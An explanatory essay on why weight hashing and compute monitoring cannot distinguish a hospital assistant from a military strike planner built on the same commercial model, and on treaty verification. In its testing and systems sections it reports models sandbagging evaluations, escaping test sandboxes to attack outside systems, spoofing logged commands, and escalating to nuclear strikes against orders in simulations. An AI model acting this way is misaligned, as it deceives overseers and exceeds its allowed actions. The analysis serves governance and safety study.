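# Military Capability Built Around Unmodified Commercial AI Models, and What Weight Inspection Misses

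## How a fixed model becomes part of a military system

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train general-purpose models and sell access to them for office work, programming, research and other uses. Armed forces now buy them too. In spring 2026 the US Defense Department, now called the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. In the same release, it reported that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, in five months.

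A model can serve a military without any retraining, because other software can feed it military data and act on its output. This makes military AI harder to limit by international agreement. The most concrete thing to inspect is the model itself, a file of numbers that an inspector can copy, measure and compare, but those numbers can stay the same when the model is put to military use. The system is military mostly because of the software, data and people around the model, which an inspector who looked only at the numbers would not see.

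### From a question to an action

Training sets a model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterward, even as the model answers questions. When a user types a question, the computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats. The model stores nothing between calls. A model with weights $\theta$ draws its output $y$ from a distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where the prompt $x$ is everything in the model's input. With $\theta$ fixed, any difference in what the system does, apart from chance, must come from $x$ or from what other software does with $y$.

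Engineers call the trained model at the centre of a larger system the base model and the software around it the scaffold, but the terms are not settled. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses "harness" for the layer that mediates between a model and its environment, excluding the weights and training data. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair $\langle M, H \rangle$ of model and harness. Weight inspection examines $M$ but not $H$, which in the paper's account supplies observations, selects what goes into the prompt, runs the control loop, carries out actions, stores state and checks the results.

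In a hypothetical hospital, the supply office runs an assistant built on a commercial model. On a Friday afternoon, a pharmacist types, "Do we have enough saline for the weekend, and if not, can you order more?" Before passing the question to the model, the scaffold adds standing instructions ("you help hospital staff manage supplies") and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the required input format. It then searches the hospital's records for saline use over the past few weekends and adds those lines to the prompt. This last step, called retrieval, gives the model facts that were not in its training data without changing its weights.

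The model's first output is a tool call, which is only text, such as `check_stock(item="saline 1 L", site="east wing")`. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for software developers, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The scaffold runs the query, gets a result of 140 bags, appends it to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. Weekend use averages 210 bags, so the model outputs a second call, `place_order`, for 100 more. Permissions determine which actions go ahead automatically, which wait for a person and which the software blocks. This hospital lets small orders go ahead automatically, so the scaffold sends the order to the supplier. The model then writes the pharmacist an ordinary reply, and the cycle stops.

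That cycle of planning, calling a tool, reading the result and planning again is the agent loop. Anthropic's version is a few lines of code that keep running as long as the model's response contains a tool request. The loop can also end because the response has grown too long or the model refuses. Refusals matter for military users because a provider can train a model to turn down some kinds of work, but the loop itself works the same way whatever the task. *The Controllability Trap*, a 2026 proposal for governing military AI agents, similarly describes the systems now entering military service as interpreting goals in ordinary language, planning in several steps and calling tools.

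One detail in the developer guide bears directly on inspection. The model never receives the code behind a tool. It receives the description that the developer wrote and the result that comes back. So `check_stock` could count bags of saline or air-launched missiles, and nothing in the model would need to change for it to work in either case. (The descriptions and results may well give the game away to the model, which is where a refusal could come in. They do not give it away to someone who has only the weights.)

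Fine-tuning is different because it changes the model file. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it as additional training after the main run, on much less data and often to bring out specific skills. They found that it typically cost less than 1% of the original training. In several of the systems they surveyed, developers had to fine-tune a model before it could use a calculator or a web browser. Buyers can now usually skip that step. Anthropic notes that it has already optimised its model on thousands of successful examples of using some common tools, such as those for running commands and editing files. The commercial file therefore already includes the skill of using tools, and the customer adds the tools. Because companies train models with particular scaffolds in mind, the weights and the scaffold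 are less separate than the notation $\langle M, H \rangle$ suggests.

### One file, two assistants

Suppose an air force headquarters obtains the same model file as the hospital and builds a strike-planning assistant on it. An officer asks which aircraft could reach a certain bridge before dawn on Thursday, and with what weapons. The system handles this request in the same steps as the saline order. The scaffold adds instructions and a tool list, retrieves records on the bridge and the air defences around it, and sends the prompt. The model outputs calls to look up the munitions stock at two airfields and then the readiness of a squadron, followed by a call that files a draft plan. An officer approves or rejects the draft.

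| | Hospital supply assistant | Strike-planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keep wards stocked, avoid waste | Match targets to aircraft and weapons |
| Database | Stock levels, past use, supplier prices | Target files, air defences, unit readiness |
| Tools | Check stock, place order | Check munitions, check squadron, file draft plan |
| Permissions | Small orders go through automatically | Every plan waits for an officer |
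| Users | Pharmacists and buyers | Targeting staff |
| Fingerprint of the weights | `7c1e…b09d` | `7c1e…b09d` |

Instructions, database, tools and permissions roughly match components in Gertler and colleagues' eight-part breakdown of a scaffold. The breakdown omits users, which is reasonable for a software specification, but they may be the most informative row for an arms-control inspector. All five can change quickly. Gertler and colleagues point out that a scaffold may differ between releases, between runs, and even within a run if an agent edits its own tools. If someone replaced the left column with the right overnight, the hospital's computers would be running a strike planner by morning with the same weights file.

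The digital fingerprint, or hash, in the last row is a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file of almost any length. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), issued by NIST, the US government's standards agency, specifies the common procedures. One of them, SHA-256, reduces a file to 256 bits. Any change to the file will, with very high probability, produce a different string, and finding two different files with the same string is computationally infeasible. An inspector who hashes the hospital's file and the headquarters' file and gets `7c1e…b09d` both times can be confident that the files are identical bit for bit. If the agreement lists that string as the hash of an approved commercial model, both sites pass.

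The check reliably detects changes to the weights. If the headquarters had fine-tuned its copy even slightly, the strings would no longer match. But a mismatch does not show the purpose or size of the change. It would appear whether a hospital retrained its copy on drug names, an air force retrained its copy on target folders, or a technician only stored the weights at lower precision to save memory.

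In practice a model comes as several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a bundle, which can include weights, configuration files and datasets, and puts one digital signature over the whole list. The signature confirms that the model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has tampered with it since. The format is designed to counter supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips a doctored model to a customer. Google (2025) explained on its security blog that signing is needed because models are "an uninspectable collection of weights", so a user cannot tell whether one is sound by looking at it. The two assistants raise a separate problem that better tools for reading weights would not solve, because the weights are the same at both sites.

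### What testing can add

Inspectors with access to the weights can also run the model and test it, for example by giving it target-selection problems or measuring how much it helps with a dangerous task. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a method in which the inspector tests a model, records its hash as a fingerprint, and later compares it with the hash of the deployed model. If the two match, the test results apply to the deployed model. To make the comparison hard to fake, the hashing would take place inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about the code it is running. They judged the method nearly solved in theory, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand a determined state.

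Such a test shows less than it seems to. A high score shows that the model can do something, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't because, as Scher and Thiergart note, evaluators may fail to draw out a model's full ability, and the developer or the model itself may deliberately lower the score. Some risks also arise only once the model interacts with the world. The problem is more serious in the invented case, because the bare model scores the same wherever the inspector tests it. If it plans strikes well enough to fail the test, the hospital's copy fails too. If it passes because it knows nothing about bridges and air defences, the headquarters' database supplies that information.

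An inspector without the weights has to rely on behaviour alone. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identify the model inside a coding agent by giving the agent pairs of small programming tasks. They record whether it checks its own edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a specification and a test contradict each other. Across 24 models and three scaffolds, they identified the correct model 91% to 99% of the time when they had reference records for it. When they added models without such records, balanced accuracy fell to about 80%. They had to build separate references for each scaffold, and they caution that a behavioural match does not prove that two models share the same weights. The tester must also run the scaffold on a machine they control, which a military headquarters would be unlikely to allow.

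Even in ordinary commerce, the model name a service advertises is weak evidence of which weights it runs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. It also cites work by Cai and colleagues showing that simple comparisons of outputs can fail because harmless randomness makes the same model answer differently between runs.

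A fingerprint could cover more than the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider commits to the weights and the serving configuration together, and a protected chip signs each output as the product of that combination. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) uses one hash for the weights, $H(\theta)$, and others for the runtime policies, the sampling settings and the serving code, which makes clear that verifying the weights does not verify the rest. If the extra hashes covered the standing instructions, the hospital and the headquarters would no longer produce the same strings. The inspector would then know that the two configurations differ, but not which one plans strikes, and the hashes might still not cover the databases, the systems behind the tools or the people using the system. *Referential Security as a New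 Paradigm for AI Evaluations* also says that the necessary system for managing cryptographic keys does not yet exist for AI.

### Where the model runs

Whether an inspector can access the weights depends on whose computers hold them. The simplest arrangement is the provider's public service. The hospital's scaffold runs on its own machines and sends each prompt over the internet to the company, which runs the model and returns the output. The hospital has no weights file to hash, so the inspector would have to go to the company, which can see the prompts but serves the same model to many customers.

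With a government cloud, the provider stays involved, but the model runs in an environment that the government has approved. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work in August 2026, after months of security testing. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a separate agreement covering military use, under which deployment is cloud-only and OpenAI runs and updates the safety software. The company says it does not supply models without safety training or deploy models on edge devices (computers in the field). That rules out a military version without safety training, but it does not establish that the military's model file is identical to the public one. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls the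 models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", which could mean altered weights or only different instructions and filters.

Vincent also quotes an official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and uses it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributes the difference to GenAI.mil's setup, which gave no programming access to the models, no way to build agents and no connection to an inbox. This is one person's impression, and it compares different models as well as different scaffolds. The point about agents also seems to conflict with the War Department release, which credits GenAI.mil's users with building hundreds of thousands of them. The department may count anything with saved instructions as an agent, or access may vary between offices.

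On an air-gapped network, the provider no longer handles the daily traffic. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* page describes the product's air-gapped version as completely disconnected from the public internet and Google's own cloud. In April 2026, Sambi (2026), a Google vice president, presented the product line as a way to bring Gemini models to wherever a customer keeps its data, with Google supplying the hardware for the air-gapped version. The weights would then sit on the customer's premises, where an inspector could in principle hash them if the customer allowed it.

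The Pentagon's Impact Levels describe how sensitive a network's data is and do not necessarily indicate whether the network is air-gapped, or isolated from other networks. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that Impact Level 6 covers secret data and that Level 7 is a semi-official term for more highly classified material. The eight companies' agreements cover both levels, and Google Cloud has announced Level 6 authorisation for its disconnected product.

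In a fourth arrangement, the user runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, entirely on its own hardware. This was the usual option before companies offered their leading models for disconnected sites. Google Cloud says that organisations that had to keep data on their own premises could once use only open-source models and tools, and mostly had to assemble the system themselves. Because the model file is public, anyone with access to the machine can easily check its fingerprint, but they can alter the file just as easily without a company there to detect the change.

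### Military systems with more than one model

The invented headquarters runs a single unmodified commercial model, but real ones are likely to mix several. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) traces how military AI grew from narrow computer-vision tools into broader systems that combine data and support targeting and planning, including the Maven Smart System, which NATO has also acquired. The older vision tools remained in use after language models arrived. A strike-planning assistant might well call an image recogniser trained on pictures of tanks and missile launchers. Commercial agents also mix models. Guo and colleagues let $M$ stand for a set of models, with the scaffold sending each part of a task to whichever model suits it.

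The weights of these components can reveal their purpose. An inspector who ran the image recogniser on a few hundred photographs would soon find out what it was for. Rules aimed at such models are at least conceivable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which proposes verifying compliance partly by monitoring chips, gives the example of a restriction on frontier models specialised for military purposes, perhaps specified through limits on the use of weapons data. The headquarters' language model would comply with a limit on training data, since nobody trained it on anything military. The paper's definition of data also includes prompts and outputs, so a broader version of the rule could cover the target files that the scaffold retrieves, but enforcing it would mean inspecting something other than weights.

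The recogniser presents the opposite problem, because the inspector would first have to learn that it exists. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, and they concede that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow military applications. A model that finds tanks in photographs can be small enough to train far below that scale.

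## The case for inspecting models and computing power

The main proposals for agreements on models and chips are meant to limit how capable the shared model file can become, which would limit every system built on it. Supporters can concede that inspectors can't use the file's fingerprint to tell the hospital from the strike-planning headquarters, because these proposals aren't designed to separate military systems from civilian ones.

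### Capping the model to cap the system

A scaffold can hand the headquarters' model target files and munitions tables, but the model still has to work out which records matter, choose the right tools and turn the results into a plan. If it loses the thread after five steps, a bigger database won't help much. Write $C(M,H)$ for what a model $M$ can do inside a scaffold $H$. The most that anyone can get out of the model is then

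$$C^*(M) = \max_H C(M,H).$$

If an agreement keeps every model in the world at or below some level $M_0$, and stronger models also do better in their best scaffolds, then no system can exceed $C^*(M_0)$, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose. The agreement therefore limits every system without requiring inspectors to examine scaffolds.

This is true almost by definition, because the maximum covers even scaffolds that nobody has written yet. For the same reason, negotiators can't know the maximum when they set the cap. In an illustrative example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) of training when the model answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ when it can sample many answers or reason for longer. That hundredfold reduction would take a developer from $10^{26}$, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked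 US executive order, to well below the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$.

Inspection is also practical. Strong base models are scarce because making one takes thousands of costly, specialised chips, which few organisations have. Baker and colleagues note that chips are fairly specialised and hard to hide in quantity, while datasets and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has countless other uses. Frontier models also take many people, any of whom might reveal the project, whereas a few programmers can write a scaffold in an ordinary office. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini.

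*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, and it would let people keep using existing models. It would limit military systems as a side effect.

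### Declared and undeclared computing

Such a treaty needs a way to find out how the chips have been used. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a "Prover", such as a government or company, declares its large computing clusters and what it used them for, and a "Verifier" checks the declaration. They adapted the structure from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete.

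For declared uses, the Verifier first confirms that the Prover really did the training or other work it described (subgoal 1.A), then that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require (1.B). For undeclared uses, it looks for hidden work on known clusters (2.A) and for hidden clusters (2.B). A sensible cheat would choose whichever of the four the Verifier checks worst, so the chance of detection is roughly

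$$P \approx \min(p_{1A},\, p_{1B},\, p_{2A},\, p_{2B}).$$

Even excellent checks on declared data centres are of little use if nobody can find the undeclared ones. The scheme addresses this through redundancy, using six layers that could each cover all four subgoals in a full version.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On-chip security features | AI chips keep signed records of their own work | Chips may have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture |
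| 2. Off-chip network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| 3. Off-chip analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers check whether declared work explains them | Estimates are imprecise |
| 4. Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
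| 5. Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| 6. National intelligence activities | States use their own spies, intercepts and hacking | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think states could set up the last three fairly quickly, but expect determined states to get around the technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) begins some of that work by proposing a way to log a cluster's traffic when neither side trusts the other's processors. The logs would supply raw evidence for subgoals 1.A and 2.A but would not help find hidden clusters.

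Hidden clusters may be the weak point in monitoring computing power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates a developer who spreads one training run over many sites, each too small to fall under the monitoring in Scher and colleagues' treaty. In the simulation, 101 sites match the computing power used to train GPT-4, and 625 match that used for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. Ordinary internet speeds of 100 megabits a second roughly triple the cost of a training run of $10^{25}$ operations, which a state could presumably still afford. But the developer would have to buy the chips, and the treaty's main defence is tracking chips from the factory.

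### Telling training from ordinary use

A treaty that bans large training runs but permits inference, the ordinary running of a trained model, needs a way to tell them apart. This is hard because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart see the most promise in the connections between chips. In large-scale training, thousands of chips must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, and a full set of gradients is about as big as the model. Inference only needs to move text in and out.

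One proposal is to group chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones, say one megabit a second, between pods. At 16 bits per weight, one set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B is about 6.5 trillion bits. A standard 400-gigabit link carries that in 16 seconds, but a one-megabit link takes 75 days. Compressing the gradients to one bit per weight would cut the time to about five days, which is still far too slow for training, because training repeats the exchange many thousands of times. The same one-megabit link can carry tens of thousands of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) every second.

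Inspectors could check the cabling with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. But a pod can still train a model by itself, although 128 H100s at typical efficiency would need more than seven months to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. The restriction could also interfere with permitted work on images or video.

Power use is easier to measure but also easier to fake. Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator might disguise training as inference by running it 20% slower, a delay that a state would willingly accept. They propose letting inspectors see the code once, record the chips' power use during approved work, and afterward look only for departures from that pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates for the method. Researchers have started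 to test detection methods against attempts to evade them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a classifier that uses counters already built into the chips and was tested against operators who try to fool it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of electrical recordings in which some training runs are hidden inside declared inference.

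Re-running the work gives stronger evidence. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, and the Verifier repeats a random sample of it on a computer that both sides trust. For a training run, the Verifier starts from one saved copy of the weights and checks that the declared data and code produce the next. For inference, it gives the same model the same prompt and compares the outputs. A clever operator might still construct a log that reproduces correctly without having done the work, so Baker and colleagues add further tests, such as requiring the operator to process its training data in a verifiably random order.

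The Verifier only has to repeat enough of the work to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation. At typical efficiency, a thousand H100s can perform about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 90 days, so their operator would have to account for about two-thirds of their chip time to rule out a run of $10^{24}$ operations. An operator with 10,000 chips would have to account for 97%, because the same run would take up a smaller share of the chip time.

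### One question from the headquarters

Suppose the headquarters is in a country that has signed such a treaty, and the officer's question about the bridge, with everything the scaffold adds, makes a 5,000-token prompt.

The headquarters may not have to declare anything, because the treaty's monitoring starts above 16 chips, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that around ten could run some of the best models of 2024. If the model runs in a large declared data centre instead, the prompt, at less than a tenth of a megabit, passes easily through the slow link. Power readings would not distinguish it from a hospital's query of similar length. The query rightly passes every check, because the treaty allows inference on existing models.

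Re-running the query would show that the declared model produced the plan from the declared prompt. The Verifier needs the full prompt to do this, including the target files. It may also need other people's prompts, because servers process queries in batches and, in some models, a query's path through the network depends on what else is in the batch. Baker and colleagues propose replaying the whole batch, which here could include queries from other targeting staff.

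*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) shows that the technique works. It describes a separate server that catches thieves smuggling weights out inside ordinary-looking answers by checking how likely the declared model was to produce each token. In tests on an open-weight Qwen model, the check limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the output's capacity for smuggling, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy server would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. A military might welcome that protection on its own premises but be less willing to let a foreign inspector run the checking server.

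Baker and colleagues foresaw the difficulty, and give "states' classified intelligence" as an example of data that is risky even to store. They suggest that large organisations keep their own logs and submit them only on request, or that the operator delete the logs after a few days if nothing looks wrong. Either measure makes storage safer, but a person or an automated system still has to examine the prompts.

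### Checking a prompt without reading it

The usual proposal for that step is confidential computing, which runs programs inside protected areas of a chip called trusted execution environments. The headquarters and the inspectors would each supply encrypted data to a program that both had approved. The chip would decrypt the data only inside the protected area, run the program, and release a signed result, possibly as short as "compliant" or "not compliant". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted the approach with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined for confidential safety tests.

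Those partners had little reason to attack the hardware, but a state that is hiding something does, and it has the chips in its own building. Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. Other companies' hardware protections have a poor record too. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's protective technologies in 2024 alone. Some flaws can't be fixed without replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

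The headquarters also has reason to be suspicious, because someone could have rigged the program to send out secrets through its answers. A thousand yes-or-no answers come to only 125 bytes, which is too little for a target file but enough for the coordinates of a bridge. A single verdict on a whole month of queries would leak far less. Baker and colleagues also describe a physical alternative, in which the inspectors supply and secure the computers while the host guards the room and controls everything that leaves it. That seems more realistic for military data in the near term, though it means bringing the target files to a machine that the other side built.

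Better hardware would also not settle what the program should look for. Under a ban on large training runs, the program could confirm that the headquarters ran an approved model, and the strike plan would still be legal. Catching the plan would require a rule about how models are used and software that can recognise a breach. Scher and Thiergart sketch a classifier that one country writes and another must run on all its queries, using less than a tenth of the computing power needed to run the model. It could miss most violations and still be useful, since a serious violator would probably make many queries. But they expect false alarms, so they want people, perhaps an isolated multinational committee, to check whatever it flags. For a targeting system, the committee would be reading the prompts that the secrecy was meant to protect.

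They also advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can get in. Putting a commercial model on an air-gapped military network instead places it where inspectors cannot easily go.

### Models already in circulation

The case for inspection assumes that the cap is worth verifying, which depends on how capable a model must be for dangerous military use. A cap can prevent such use if it requires a model stronger than any that exists, but it comes too late if today's models are enough, because the weights are already on military servers and anyone can download the open ones. Scher and colleagues' limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP is lower than the training compute of two open-weight models that were already public when they wrote, and their treaty would not recall either one. DeepSeek-R1 used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about $5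 \times 10^{24}$.

They accept that once a model exists that could cause catastrophe through inference alone, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. This is why they urge stopping before such a model exists. Most of the dangers they have in mind are still to come, such as AI that automates its own development, or that undermines nuclear deterrence and tempts a state to strike first. AI that speeds up military staff work is a modest problem by comparison. A cap on new models would still affect the headquarters, since each stronger model it installed could improve its planning with little change to the scaffold.

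This reply is persuasive for tasks that no current model can do in any scaffold, but it doesn't help with tasks that current models already do. With each year of delay, models also become able to do more of these tasks.

The cap would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train today could be trained within a $10^{24}$ FLOP limit in just over two years. They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the size of a training run will remain a sufficient guide to danger. Baker and colleagues expect any fixed limit to fail eventually, and see verification as a way to monitor the newest models while governments prepare defences.

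Supporters of the cap can fairly ask what would work better against a state. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Ansari still considers training thresholds necessary as a first screen for models that need closer attention.

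## The case for regulating whole systems, or their use

A cap on base models would treat the hospital and the air force headquarters alike, because both run the same base model. Other proposals would treat them differently by changing the covered object, which is what an agreement defines, counts and restricts. Some researchers want agreements to cover the deployed system, which includes the model and its scaffold, data, tools, permissions and users. Others, including some governments, would not restrict the technology and would have states agree on conduct, such as keeping a human in charge of any decision to use force.

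### Why the system might be the right object

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. Because their definition includes use, the invented air force's strike-planning assistant counts as a military system from the day the targeting staff log in, even though nobody in the air force developed the headquarters' model. Strictly, a saline assistant in a military hospital would count too, but it would probably not be restricted, because Fujimoto and Benz want to limit only applications that pose substantial risks to public safety, deterrence or the global balance of power.

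They worry most about armed forces letting such systems influence decisions. In one experiment they cite, Rivera and colleagues (2024) prompted five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as military or foreign policy decision-makers for rival nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

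These were text simulations, and even the newer models are now well behind the best. But Rivera and colleagues turned commercial models into decision-makers using only prompts. The prompt assigned the role, and the list of available actions included using nuclear weapons. If that action had been left off the list, the same models could not have chosen it. Supporters of model inspection could reply that every model escalated, which suggests a tendency in the weights that inspectors could test for.

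Research on coding agents also supports the system view. Gertler and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to attribute an action to an agent must first identify the system that acted, and that this system is the model and scaffold together. In one of their examples, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and compromised some of the company's own research infrastructure and other organisations' systems. OpenAI then built a new test for this behaviour and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with a production scaffold and instructions instead of the research set-up. The figure applies only to that test, but an inspector who had only the weights could not tell which set-up a customer was running.

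Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make a similar claim about performance. Let $B(M,H)$ be the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$ on some benchmark. They compare how much the score varies across scaffolds when the model stays fixed with how much it varies across models when the scaffold stays fixed:

$$HV(M) = \mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)].$$

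They argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, $HV$ is often at least as large as $MV$. Because a model stores nothing between calls, they say, recovering from a failed tool call or keeping track of the goal over many steps depends heavily on the scaffold. In one set of programming tasks, six leading models using the same scaffold scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another, while changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points.

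Zhang and colleagues say an experiment would prove them wrong if it varied both the model and the scaffold and found that the choice of model mattered more. They also exclude short tasks and comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the rest. Their thesis is therefore compatible with the case for a cap, which rests on the best result any scaffold can get from a model, not on how much results vary between scaffolds. But the thesis also suggests that if a cap worked and the leading states' models ended up about equally strong, scaffolds could account for much of the remaining difference between their military systems, which would be awkward for the cap's supporters.

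Most of this evidence comes from programming, and Gertler and colleagues call it a hypothesis that the findings extend to other kinds of work. But the argument about authority to act doesn't depend on benchmarks. At the invented headquarters, an officer must approve every plan. Someone could change that rule so that small strikes go ahead automatically, as small saline orders do at the hospital. That would make the headquarters considerably more dangerous without making the model more capable.

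### Intrusive inspections and changing software

Regulating the whole system would require inspecting it, which could expose military secrets. Weight inspectors examine what may be a commercial product, but inspectors of the headquarters' system would want to see the target files, the tools and the rules on when the software may act without human approval, all of which an enemy could exploit. Fujimoto and Benz accept that arms control can be destabilising if it reveals a country's weaknesses.

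They also explain why the nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the pattern of neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the host. An inspector comparing weights would have similar trouble telling the hospital from the headquarters, but Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent measurement that would reveal a dangerous AI system before it does harm. The headquarters could also replace its scaffold in an afternoon, whereas a missile changes little between visits.

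Biological weapons may be a closer comparison. The 1972 convention that bans them still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz blame the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of the research, and the civilian uses of most of the techniques. They expect military AI to be harder to verify because software is intangible, changes quickly and passes through complicated supply chains.

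Defenders of system rules can reasonably answer that fast-changing software doesn't have to be frozen to be regulated. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record for scaffolds that lists what the developer released, which parts may change and what configuration was in place when a run began. It also logs each important change during the run, who requested and authorised it, and the state at the end. If the headquarters stopped requiring an officer's approval, the change would appear in the record. They designed the record for procurement, audits and benchmarks, not for treaties, but it would let an inspector follow a changing system without approving every update.

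An agent that can disable an approval could also leave that change out of the log, so Gertler and colleagues want the log kept where the agent can't write to it and checked against independent observations. Investigators of the July 2026 incident found that agents had spoofed parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, so that some recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. The instances were small in scale, but the agents had no government helping them.

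This approach has less of an answer to the problem of secrecy. Fujimoto and Benz want states to negotiate which components to open to inspection, such as weights, code, training data and logs, and to use methods that keep the rest private. They also suggest limiting computing power only for military AI, which would spare civilian developers, and propose research into whether computing power is a better indicator of danger in military uses than elsewhere. Their position therefore combines system rules with the chip-based approach.

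However, a military-only limit works poorly for unmodified commercial models. The company has already done the expensive training for its civilian customers, and the headquarters needs only enough chips to run the model. Counting the company's training run toward the limit would restrict civilian AI too, while excluding it would let the headquarters stay well below the limit.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that getting every major military power to open its AI systems seems impossible for now. They cite the February 2026 expiry of New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear warheads. They instead recommend proceeding cautiously with AI and continuing to talk, which is sensible but does not solve the inspection problem.

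### Agreeing on conduct instead

Rivals that won't open their systems to each other can still make promises about how they will use them. A promise that a person will decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon applies equally to an unmodified model, a fine-tuned one and a conventional computer program, so negotiators don't need to define a scaffold or count chips.

Governments have already made statements of this kind. In 2019, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States and China, endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The principles affirm that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In November 2024, the White House wrote that President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping had affirmed the need for human control over the decision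 to use nuclear weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose 2024 paper Fujimoto and Benz build on, would go further and ban states from using autonomous weapons independently of humans.

Fujimoto and Benz make perhaps the best argument for such rules, even though they also want inspections. They suggest that each country should insist on its adversaries keeping human control, because even generals it distrusts may be less dangerous than a fully autonomous system built to win. Their historical example, in which the United States had good reason to be glad of a person in the Soviet system, is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required Petrov to notify the leadership, but he judged the report a false alarm instead. It later emerged that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off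 clouds as missiles.

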